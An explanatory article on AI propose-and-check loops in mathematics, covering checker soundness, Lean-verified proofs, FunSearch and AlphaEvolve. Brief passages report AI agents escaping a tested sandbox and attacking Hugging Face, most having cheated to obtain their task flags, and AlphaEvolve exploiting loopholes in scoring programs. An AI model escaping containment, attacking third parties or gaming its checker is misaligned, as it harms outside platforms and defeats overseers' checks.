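# Code execution as the checker in AI-driven mathematics and chemical synthesis

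## The propose-and-check loop and what a pass establishes

A propose-and-check system searches for a mathematical object, a proof, a program or a plan by generating many candidates and keeping those that a separate program accepts. The proposer generates the candidates, and the checker accepts, rejects or scores them. The proposer is now usually a large language model, which writes text by predicting what comes next. These models produce plausible wrong answers along with right ones, and a checker can sort them without a person reading each one. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly attributed the commercial interest in AI mathematics to the way it combines the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

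In each turn of the loop, the system sends the model a prompt containing the problem and, often, some of the best earlier candidates. The model writes a new candidate, and a computer runs the checker on it. Depending on the result, the system keeps or discards the candidate, and it may add the score or error message to the next prompt. The loop repeats, sometimes millions of times. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, the candidates are short programs and the checker scores their output. With Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, the candidates are proofs. In an automated laboratory, they are procedures, and instruments supply the result.

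When a program checks the proof, nobody has to trust the proposer or even know what it is. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open mathematical problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean, and anyone can have an AI agent try one. The agent runs on its owner's machine and submits a proof, which counts if a proof checker accepts it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

One way to factor 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime in order. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd works, giving 83 × 97. A quicker way is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Whichever way the factors were found, the same single multiplication confirms them.

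The gap widens with size. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no published method recovers such primes from their product in a practical time on an ordinary computer. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty, although nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, notes that no AI company has publicly announced a way to break RSA.

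The P versus NP problem is the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) traces it to the logician Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Gödel observed that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could take over mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions. The modern problem grew out of Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on theorem proving. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a "warmup" to the original. The result shows that computing the permanent, a certain polynomial in the entries of an n-by-n table, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The loop relies on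 checking an answer being easier than finding one, and because P versus NP is still open, that advantage is established for most problems only relative to the best methods found so far.

### What a checker tests

Suppose a program is meant to accept a pair of whole numbers only if their product is 8,051. That condition, the exact property to be tested, is its specification. The program is sound if it never accepts a pair that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects a pair that has it. A version that compares only last digits would accept 13 and 17, whose product is 221, so it is unsound. A version that also requires both numbers to appear in a table of primes below 90 would reject 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051, so it is incomplete but still sound. Unsoundness is usually worse for a search, because an incomplete checker loses good candidates, while an unsound one lets bad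 candidates into the results and then into the model's next prompt.

The sound and complete version accepts the pair 1 and 8,051, which doesn't help someone who wants to break 8,051 into smaller factors. This is a false pass, an accepted candidate that lacks the property people care about. The program has no bug, but whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that both factors exceed 1.

The trusted base of a check is everything that must be correct for its result to be reliable. For the multiplication, it includes the arithmetic routine, the compiler and the hardware. A far larger example is the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where certain functions equal zero. Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026 after finding it with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean version fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized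 Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how the mathematician Michael Rubinstein rechecked it. He scanned the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption unnoticed, compiled all of them, listed the axioms on which the theorems depend (Lean's three standard ones), and replayed every file through Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. These checks remove the need to trust the 17 million lines themselves. The trusted base is now mainly the axioms, the assumption that the two kernels do not share an error, and five theorem statements, which are short enough that Rubinstein prints them and explains why they express what mathematicians mean.

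Four kinds of check recur in mathematics and chemistry. An exact decision uses a finite computation to settle whether a candidate has the specified property, such as multiplying proposed factors to see whether they give the original number. A numerical score rates the candidate, for instance by counting the points in a set, so that a search can select the better of two acceptable candidates. A proxy check tests something correlated with the property of interest, such as by comparing a planned reaction with reactions in a database. A physical measurement involves carrying out the candidate experimentally and reading an instrument.

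Different kinds of checks support conclusions of very different strength. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that every result should state both the claim that the evidence justifies and the stronger claim that it does not. For a proof or program that passes its checker, the justified claim is that the candidate meets the stated formal or programmatic constraints. A model's prediction justifies only the claim that this model supports the candidate, which falls short of experimental proof. A robotic laboratory can show that it made or optimised its target under specified criteria, but this does not show that the product is new or ready for use. Li calls sliding from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift". The scheme is useful mainly because this is easy to do when the same word, "passed", is used in all of these cases.

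### One witness or every case

The logical form of a claim also affects what a pass can establish. Goldbach's 1742 conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For one particular number, this is an existence claim, and a single example, which logicians call a witness, settles it. For instance, 3 + 97 = 100 settles it for 100. The conjecture as a whole is a universal claim about infinitely many even numbers, so no number of successful checks can prove it. Computer searches have confirmed it for every even number greater than 2 up to 4 × 10^18, but the next could still be an exception. A single exception would refute the conjecture, and a computer could verify one by trying all the pairs of smaller primes and finding that none works.

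Software tests have the same limit. "This program behaves correctly on every input" is a universal claim, and passing another test is like checking one more even number. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies this point to a July 2026 incident. The symbols in the title are logicians' labels for universal and existence claims of this type. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment in which it ran a set of AI agents. The agents escaped by chaining together vulnerabilities that no test had covered, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

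A universal claim needs a proof, which can be short because it does not go through the cases one by one. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, so their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even, and this one line covers infinitely many pairs. A proof is a finite text, so "this statement has a proof" is an existence claim with the proof as its witness. A loop that checks one candidate at a time can therefore settle a statement about infinitely many things, such as the generalized Riemann hypothesis, if it finds a proof.

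A pass establishes only the exact statement in the file. In September 2026, according to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a relaxed version of Goldbach's conjecture, and the proof passed Lean. In this version, every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture would imply the new theorem. But the two numbers can also be composites such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so the theorem does not imply Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open.

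### The Proposer Independence proposition

Kang and Kim prove that no proposer, however good, can extend what a checker can settle, a result they call Proposer Independence. Their setting has a problem a, a candidate answer w, and a check R(a, w) that always finishes with a pass or a fail. The proposer offers candidates one after another, the k-th being π(a, k), and the loop tries at most b(a) of them. The loop returns "yes", meaning that the problem has an answer, as soon as a candidate passes. If none passes within this budget, it returns "no".

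Every "yes" is right, because the loop returns "yes" only when some candidate has passed, and "has an answer" means that some candidate passes. This holds whether the candidate came from a fixed list, a person, or a model trained on every proof ever written. The proposer doesn't have to understand the candidate either. Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, reports that Alpöge's proof would fill more than 250,000 pages and that its originator did not yet fully understand it, neither of which affects whether the kernel accepts it.

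The "no" is much weaker. A family of problems is undecidable if no program returns the correct yes or no for every member. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the problem of determining whether a given program ever halts is undecidable, and Alonzo Church showed the same for determining whether a given mathematical statement has a proof that year. Kang and Kim prove that on any undecidable family, the loop with a budget returns a wrong "no" for infinitely many problems that do have an answer. If there were only finitely many wrong answers, a finite table could list them all, and a program that checked the table before returning its verdict would always be right. The family would then be decidable, which is a contradiction.

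Removing the budget replaces this fault with another. If the proposer eventually offers every possible candidate, the loop will find an answer if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. While it is running, an observer cannot tell which case applies.

A better proposer still matters a great deal in practice, because it changes the order in which candidates arrive and so finds more of the answers within a given amount of computation. The proposition establishes that there are infinitely many wrong "no" answers, but it gives no error rate, and a strong proposer's errors could all lie among problems that nobody would think to pose. The result doesn't apply to factoring, where a failed search can be conclusive. If 8,051 had no prime divisor up to its square root, about 89.7, it would be prime, so a search that tried every prime below 90 and found no divisor would have proved it prime.

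In mathematics, as Kang and Kim remark, a failed search wastes only its budget, since nobody takes it as evidence that no proof exists. When a planning program finds no way to make a molecule, a chemist learns only that this program found none with its set of reactions and within its time limit, but the temptation to conclude that none exists is greater than in mathematics.

### What the proposition assumes

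The argument also applies to a language model that samples at random and revises its candidates using earlier scores, though such a model does not look much like the fixed function π(a, k). The "yes" half assumes nothing about the proposer, and the "no" half requires the proposer to be computable, which a model run from a recorded random seed is. The model remains computable when it uses feedback, because the feedback comes from running R.

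The conditions on the check are more demanding. It must be decidable, which here means that it always finishes. Running a candidate program until it stops doesn't meet this condition, because the program may never stop. Kang and Kim's version for code therefore checks whether the program returns the required output within a set number of steps. This makes the check decidable but changes the specification, so a correct program that is too slow now fails.

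The proposition also takes R as given, so a "yes" establishes only that R holds. If R allows a factor of 1, then "yes" is the correct answer for 1 × 8,051. Gasarch (2026) raises the same worry about Lean in *AI, Math, the document-drop*, where a mistake in translating a theorem into code can lead the software to verify a different theorem from the intended one. R is also a mathematical relation, whereas the computer runs a program that somebody wrote to compute it, and the guarantee doesn't hold where the program differs from R. Kang and Kim list what must still be trusted after a proof has passed: the soundness of the checking program, the consistency of the logical theory behind it, and the adequacy of the definitions. For a claim about a deployed system, they add the fit between the mathematical model and the system.

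Empirical claims differ from the proposition in that fourth place. Take the claim that a certain reaction, run at 60 °C, turns at least 80 per cent of the starting material into the product. Calculation from axioms and definitions can't decide this claim, because its truth depends on the physical world. A program can decide whether a simulation predicts 80 per cent, or whether an instrument's reading exceeds a threshold. Both checks are decidable, but they are checks of the simulation and the reading. Inferring what is in the flask also requires a premise about the world, such as that the instrument responds to this compound and not to an impurity. A second run may also give a different reading, whereas multiplying 83 by 97 again will give the same product.

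Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, which supplies the framework, go further and hold that a machine has not learned a true probability if it relies on a blanket assumption about its data, such as that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This is a much stricter standard than working statisticians apply, and one can reject it and still accept the narrower point. A pass from an instrument is evidence whose strength depends on the measurement, so the proposition's unconditional "yes" does not apply to it. This is true even of a successful synthesis, which resembles an existence claim with the product as witness, because recognising the witness is an empirical matter.

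### Three questions for any checker

Three questions follow for anyone who wants to know what a pass is worth.

1. Does the checker test the right property?
2. Is its implementation correct?
3. Does it hold up when a search optimises against it?

A perfect yes to the first two questions would also settle the third, because a sound check of exactly the right property leaves nothing to exploit. In practice, people answer the first two by reading the specification and trying some cases, and a fault too rare to show up in a few hundred trials can account for most of the passes in a long search. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million, and one candidate in a billion is good. A billion random candidates will then yield about a thousand false passes and one real answer. A pass from the same checker is far more trustworthy when the proposer's candidates are often right.

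A search that learns from its scores moves towards whatever the checker rewards, rather than drawing at random, so it also moves towards candidates that pass only because the checker is faulty. Each of the July agents had received a hacking task with a "flag" to retrieve, a piece of data that serves as evidence of a successful break-in. Kang and Kim report that, according to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained their flag by cheating.

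## How FunSearch evolves short programs that build mathematical objects

A search has fewer ways to exploit its checker if people write most of the program and the model can rewrite only one function in it. Google DeepMind built FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", on this plan. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain, Novikov and colleagues, 2023) reported its first results. FunSearch's language model, Codey, is weak by current standards, and later systems have dropped several of the original restrictions. But many of them still run a version of the same loop, which is simple enough in FunSearch to follow by hand.

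### A small cap set by hand

The team's main example was the cap set problem, which is to find how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three different vectors sum to zero. Each vector is a list of n digits, where n is the dimension and each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Vectors are added position by position modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three digits sum to zero exactly when they are all equal or all different, which is also the matching rule in the card game Set. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, far too many for a computer to try every collection of them.

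People wrote the part of the program below, called the skeleton, and it stays fixed during the search.

```
solve(n):
    C = empty set
    for each of the 3^n vectors v, from highest priority(v) to lowest:
        if v does not complete a zero-sum triple with two vectors in C:
            add v to C
    return C

evaluate(n):
    return the number of vectors in solve(n)
```

The model may rewrite only `priority`, which assigns a number to each vector. The starting version returns 0 for every vector, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. In dimension 2, the skeleton therefore takes 00 and then 01, which rules out 02 because 00 + 01 + 02 = 00. Next it takes 10, which rules out 20 (with 00) and 22 (with 01). Then it takes 11, which rules out 12 (with 10) and 21 (with 01). No vectors remain, and the score is 4, the largest possible.

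Every priority function scores 4 in dimension 2, because any three vectors rule out at most three of the other six. The functions start to differ in dimension 3. There the constant function builds the eight vectors made only of 0s and 1s, and in dimension n it builds 2^n, which is 256 in dimension 8. The following function does better in dimension 3:

priority(a, b, c) = 1 if c = a² + b² modulo 3, and 0 otherwise.

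Nine vectors have priority 1, one for each choice of a and b: 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. The skeleton accepts all nine, which is the maximum in dimension 3. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) gives a short proof that no three of them sum to zero. If three did, their first two digits would have the form u − h, u and u + h, and their last digits would sum to 2(h₁² + h₂²). A square is 0 or 1 modulo 3, so this sum is zero only when h = 0, which would make the three vectors identical.

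The skeleton does the checking here by rejecting any vector that would complete a zero-sum triple, and `evaluate` only counts the accepted vectors. A bad priority function can produce a small cap set but never an invalid one, so the search has few ways to score well without finding a large cap set.

### The search loop

With the settings for cap sets, the search runs as follows.

```
put the starting function on each of 10 islands
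repeat:
    pick an island at random
    pick two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code
    prompt = the lower scorer, named priority_v0
             the higher scorer, named priority_v1
             the first line of priority_v2, with no body
    for each of 4 completions by the model:
        run evaluate, with limits of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory
        if it returns a valid score, store the function on the island
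    every 4 hours:
        empty the 5 islands whose best scores are lowest
        restart each with the best function from a random surviving island
```

The prompt is an unfinished program, and the model writes the missing function. The model's weights never change, so the system improves only through its stored population of functions, which it uses to build the next prompt. The evaluators run each new function in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and discard it if it crashes, exceeds a limit or returns an invalid result. A valid function stays in the population even if it performs poorly.

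An island is a separate population. A single population can fill up with variants of one mediocre idea that no small change improves, and the resets clear out islands where this has happened. Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that have the same scores on every test input, and it chooses group i with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the group's score. The temperature T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island stores 30,000 functions, and then returns to 0.1. Even at 0.1, FunSearch is about 22,000 times as likely to choose a group as one that scores one point lower. Variety must therefore come mainly from the islands and from drawing the two functions in a prompt from different groups.

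Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter functions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that the objects worth finding have structure, so a short program can describe them. One of their sets contains more than 200,000 vectors, but the function that generates it is a few lines long. They compare this preference to a search for low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects to the comparison in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), noting that about 40 lines of Matlab could find the largest cap set in any dimension by brute force, given an absurd amount of time. The objection is sound, because FunSearch also requires programs to finish within 30 seconds, and this limit matters as much as their length.

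### The records

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, where the previous record was 496. In dimensions 3 to 7, it only matched the known records. Just 4 of 140 runs found the 512-vector set. The low success rate means more computing time but doesn't weaken the result, because the 512 vectors are a certificate. Anyone can go through the 130,816 pairs, work out the one vector that would complete each triple, and confirm that it is not in the set. This proves that a cap set of size 512 exists, but not that 513 is impossible.

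The program also helped the team understand the structure of the set. The skeleton adds vectors in order of priority, so the list came out sorted: 128 vectors without a zero, then 256 with four nonzero digits, then 128 with five. The winning function depended heavily on whether digits in mirrored positions matched. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes how the team used these observations to write an explicit construction of the set, which resembles Raymond Hill's 112-vector cap set in dimension 6.

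Mathematicians care more about the growth rate C, where the largest cap set in a high dimension n has roughly C^n vectors. Combining copies of one cap set gives a cap set in a higher dimension, so every example yields a lower bound on C. The 512 vectors give a bound of only 512^(1/8), about 2.181, which is lower than the bound from Hill's set. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. In the kind FunSearch built, every vector has the same number of nonzero digits, and no two vectors have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have some position where their digits are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order. A theorem guarantees that such a set yields cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions.

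*New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised the lower bound from 2.2174 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. FunSearch then raised it to 2.2184 by finding a 12-dimensional admissible set. To understand the function that produced this set, the team changed the scoring program to subtract a millionth of a point for every high-priority vector the skeleton rejected, and continued the search. The new function was longer but easier to read. It treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1 per cent of full-size sets of this kind have that symmetry, yet all three successful runs, out of five, had found one that does.

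The team then searched only among symmetric sets, a much smaller space. One with 3,003 vectors in dimension 15 gave a lower bound of 2.2194, and one with 237,984 vectors in dimension 24 gave 2.2202. With this small increase from 2.2180, the guaranteed size of a cap set, relative to the old guarantee, doubles about every 700 dimensions. The best upper bound, 2.756, was still much higher.

### Which parts of the loop matter

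To see which components mattered, the team removed them one at a time and ran each version five times to search for the 3,003-vector set.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| The starting prompt every time, with no evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
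| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one or none, so the sizes of the sets are a better comparison. Removing the skeleton or the evolution shrank the sets most, while StarCoder's sets were still large enough to beat the old bound on C. Random edits levelled off at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The team had tuned those edits by hand using the known solutions as a guide, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the random edits.

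Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run from Pawan Kumar, a member of the team. The starting function was 1,161 vectors short of the full set. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after 1,732,100 calls. So the language model's advantage over random edits was very large at the start, but the last 75 vectors still took more than 1.6 million calls. The team estimated that a two-million-program experiment costs $800 to $1,400 and takes two days of computing.

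### Bin packing and what a score establishes

FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next appears, using as few bins as possible. First Fit puts each item into the first bin with room, and Best Fit puts it into the fullest bin that can take it. FunSearch started from Best Fit and evolved a function that scores the bins. For one family of problems, it trained on 20 instances of 120 items, with sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. In another family, the sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a humped curve similar to the distributions in many real scheduling workloads. The table gives the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins, as a percentage.

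| Rule | Even sizes, 120 items | Even sizes, 1,000 items | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Best Fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The check on the 512 vectors settles whether they form the cap set people wanted, but these scores don't settle whether a packing rule is useful. A rule has to pack items that have yet to arrive, and its score establishes only how many bins it used on the test instances. There is good evidence that the gain carries over to new instances of the same kind. All ten Weibull runs beat both older rules on test data, and *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a separate implementation of the method also beat Best Fit on the even-sized benchmarks. The score doesn't guarantee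 anything about the rule's performance on other kinds of instance.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five model-written rules and five classical ones on 6,064 bin-packing instances from 12 datasets. Best Fit came first overall. FunSearch's rule for evenly distributed item sizes came second, though it did not win any dataset outright. FunSearch's Weibull rule, listed in the table with 0.03 per cent, used the most excess bins on every dataset, including one whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution.

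*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains the specialisation. The rule for even sizes places an item where it leaves a gap of at most 7 units or, failing that, more than 21. Since no item is smaller than 20, a gap below 20 can never be filled, and the rule avoids all but the smallest of these. This helps only if enough items arrive later to fill the larger gaps. With fewer than about 90 items, Best Fit does better on average.

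Herrmann and Pallez could read the Weibull rule's code but not predict its behaviour from it, because one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, so they had to run experiments, as they would with a black box. They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for an acceptably tight gap and one for an acceptably loose gap. They tuned it for each distribution in minutes on a laptop, and it used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the even sizes and 0.12 per cent fewer on the Weibull sizes. They admit that knowing a better rule than Best Fit existed may have helped them. They also found no earlier work on these particular distributions, and so dispute that FunSearch had made a "mathematical discovery" on an established open problem. They are right about bin packing, but the objection does not apply to cap sets, an old problem on which other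 people had set the records.

### Davis's criticism and what followed

In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) predicted that generating tailored algorithms with language models would become common practice across science and industry. In a review published less than a month later, Davis wrote that FunSearch seemed "one of the most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. He thought its results were moderately interesting but not a clear advance on those of earlier AI systems, though he said he was not an expert on the mathematics.

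Much of Davis's case rests on how little the model contributes. It receives two functions and writes a third, a million times, without being told what they are for. He argues that even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no chance to use its abilities. This is slightly overstated, since the starting function has a one-line description that mentions the cap set. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe the model makes little use of the problem's context, and they call it a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

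Davis gives nearly all the credit for the symmetry to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team who had helped to prove the upper bound of 2.756. The numbers partly support him, since only 0.0004 of the total rise in the lower bound, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, came before people noticed the symmetry and narrowed the search. But they noticed it in a function that FunSearch had written. Davis also doubts that such a simple greedy skeleton was wise, but the team had tried letting the priority function take account of the vectors already chosen, and the results were no better. His question about how many other problems the team had tried is harder to dismiss, because the success rate can't be calculated from four published successes without the number of failures.

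Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a part of the program that can evolve in isolation. Davis suspects that it works only under these conditions. Theorem proving fell outside this range because a proof attempt usually fails without producing a score that the search could improve.

As a forecast, "least promising" has not held up. By December 2024 DeepMind had applied the same division of labour to programming contests that reward the best approximate answer. People wrote the backbone, a general-purpose model evolved the function that steered it, and some of the solutions beat those of the top percentile of competitors. *X-evolve* (Zhai et al., 2025) used another evolutionary search to find an admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors, which raised the cap set bound to 2.2203. DeepMind's successor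 to FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, has improved bounds on other problems and, as *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes, is not limited to Python. Herrmann and Pallez counted 1,498 citations of the FunSearch paper by June 2026, but found nobody building on the bin-packing rules themselves.

Davis's modest view of the mathematics has held up better. In November 2026 Lu proved that C exceeds 2.2292, improving on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had improved on the previous one. However, the proof reuses the 512-vector set. Lu deletes one coordinate from each vector and builds on the 160 shorter vectors that then occur twice.

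*Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026), which was produced with help from GPT-6 Astra, reports that FunSearch's 512 vectors are still the record in dimension 8. It also shows that FunSearch's set follows from much older mathematics. Holden's construction starts with a cap set of s vectors that is unchanged when two chosen coordinates change sign. If c of those vectors have zeros in both coordinates, the construction gives a cap set of 4(s + c) vectors in two more dimensions. Hill's set, published in 1973, has s = 112 and c = 16, so it gives 4 × 128 = 512 vectors, and the result is FunSearch's set up to a change of coordinates. Yet the record in dimension 8 was still 496 half a century after Hill published his set. The same construction turns a 236-vector set from 1994 into one of 1,104 vectors in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082.

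## How AlphaEvolve and later systems evolve whole search programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, lets the model rewrite whole files, including the procedure that searches for the mathematical object, whereas FunSearch let it rewrite only one short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems roughly as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
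|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model calls in a run | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores and notes on the problem |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |
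| Scores | One | Several at once |

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program and a function that scores its output, and marks with comments the blocks of code that the model may change. The model replies with edits, each quoting a passage of the current program and giving its replacement. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many candidates quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

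Testing one candidate can take about 100 hours of computing time, which would be impractical for millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve can therefore run each program on small, easy cases first and send only the promising ones on to harder cases. A second language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, though this grade is a proxy check even when the main score is exact.

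### Search mode and generalizer mode

A conventional optimisation program can typically test millions of mathematical constructions in the time a language model takes to propose a few. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) therefore have AlphaEvolve write the optimisation program, an approach they call search mode.

Suppose the task is to place 26 non-overlapping circles of any size in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In search mode, the loop works as follows.

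```
best = any valid arrangement of 26 circles
repeat:
    choose a parent program and a few others from the database
    show them to the model with their scores, and ask for edits to the parent
    child = the parent with those edits
    found = the arrangement that child reaches in 100 seconds, starting from best
    if any circles in found overlap or cross the edge: reject child
    otherwise: score child by the sum of the radii and store it
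    if that sum is higher than the sum for best: best = found
```

Programs that make large rearrangements tend to score well early on, but later the highest scorers are programs that make fine adjustments to an already good arrangement. A chain of specialised programs can therefore produce a final arrangement that none of them would have reached from a random start. This makes the process hard to interpret, but the certificate is still a list of 26 centres and radii, and anyone can check the 325 pairs for overlaps.

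In generalizer mode, a single program must produce a construction for every problem size, and its score is an average over a range of sizes. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes an example. The problem is to find the largest hypercube in a network whose points are the orderings of n objects, with two orderings joined if swapping two objects turns one into the other. A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, each joined to d others. One easy way to build a hypercube is to pair off the objects and choose, for each pair, whether to swap its two objects. With 50 objects, this gives dimension 25.

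Williamson and his collaborators scored each program by its average result for n between 10 and 50. FunSearch found larger hypercubes than they expected, and then AlphaEvolve found a much better program overnight. It appeared to work for every n, but nobody knew why, and the score covered only sizes up to 50. The mathematicians spent several days working out what the code was doing. They arrived at a construction whose dimension grows like n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. (A hypercube can't have more corners than there are orderings, so d is at most log₂(n!), or 214 for 50 objects.)

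Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode for the finite-field Kakeya problem, and other AI tools later proved and formalised one of the constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve was given earlier solutions only for small n. Williamson says that AlphaEvolve does less well on many other problems, and that most current uses of language models in mathematics work differently.

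### Results on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent, including the kissing-number problem in 11 dimensions. Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Davis had criticised the FunSearch work for not reporting how many problems were tried, but Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem, including those they attempted only briefly. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

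They did most of their tests of the system itself on an autocorrelation problem. Given a non-negative function f on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, compute

R(f) = (the largest value, over all t, of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx) / (∫ f(x) dx)²

and choose f to make R(f) as small as possible. A constant function gives R = 2. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be the minimum. Before AlphaEvolve, numerical searches had reached 1.50992.

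Runs with 20 parallel threads beat this record much sooner than runs with 2, but made more model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost roughly a tenth as much, because its price per token (a word or piece of a word) was 15 to 30 times lower. The cheapest way to beat the record was to run the cheap model many times for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that used both, perhaps because the cheap model's weaker suggestions added variety.

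Georgiev and colleagues think the method suits problems with a smooth score that a search can improve in small steps. One of their problems asks for cylinders that all touch one another. A count of contacts doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wide one, so they scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search did better. They consider AlphaEvolve good at finding constructions that were within reach of known ideas but that nobody had spent the time to find. They doubt it is the right tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They also saw it exploit loopholes in badly designed scoring programs.

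In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026), a geometer and outside user of AlphaEvolve, describes trying it on three open problems in combinatorics, with about ten experiments on each. A typical run took 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. Much of his effort went into the scoring program. For Rota's basis conjecture, which concerns rearranging sets of vectors, complete successes were so rare that he gave partial credit for each valid column. He also tested programs on several random relabellings of the same instance and typically kept the worst score, so that a program could not do well by relying on the labels. He presents the results as algorithms and conjectures, not proofs.

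### What one hint changed

The advice in the prompt strongly affected results, and AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. The clearest example concerns Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a plane whose coordinates come from a finite field, a number system with only q elements. The plane has q² points, and a set N of them is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in N. The aim is to leave as many points as possible out of N.

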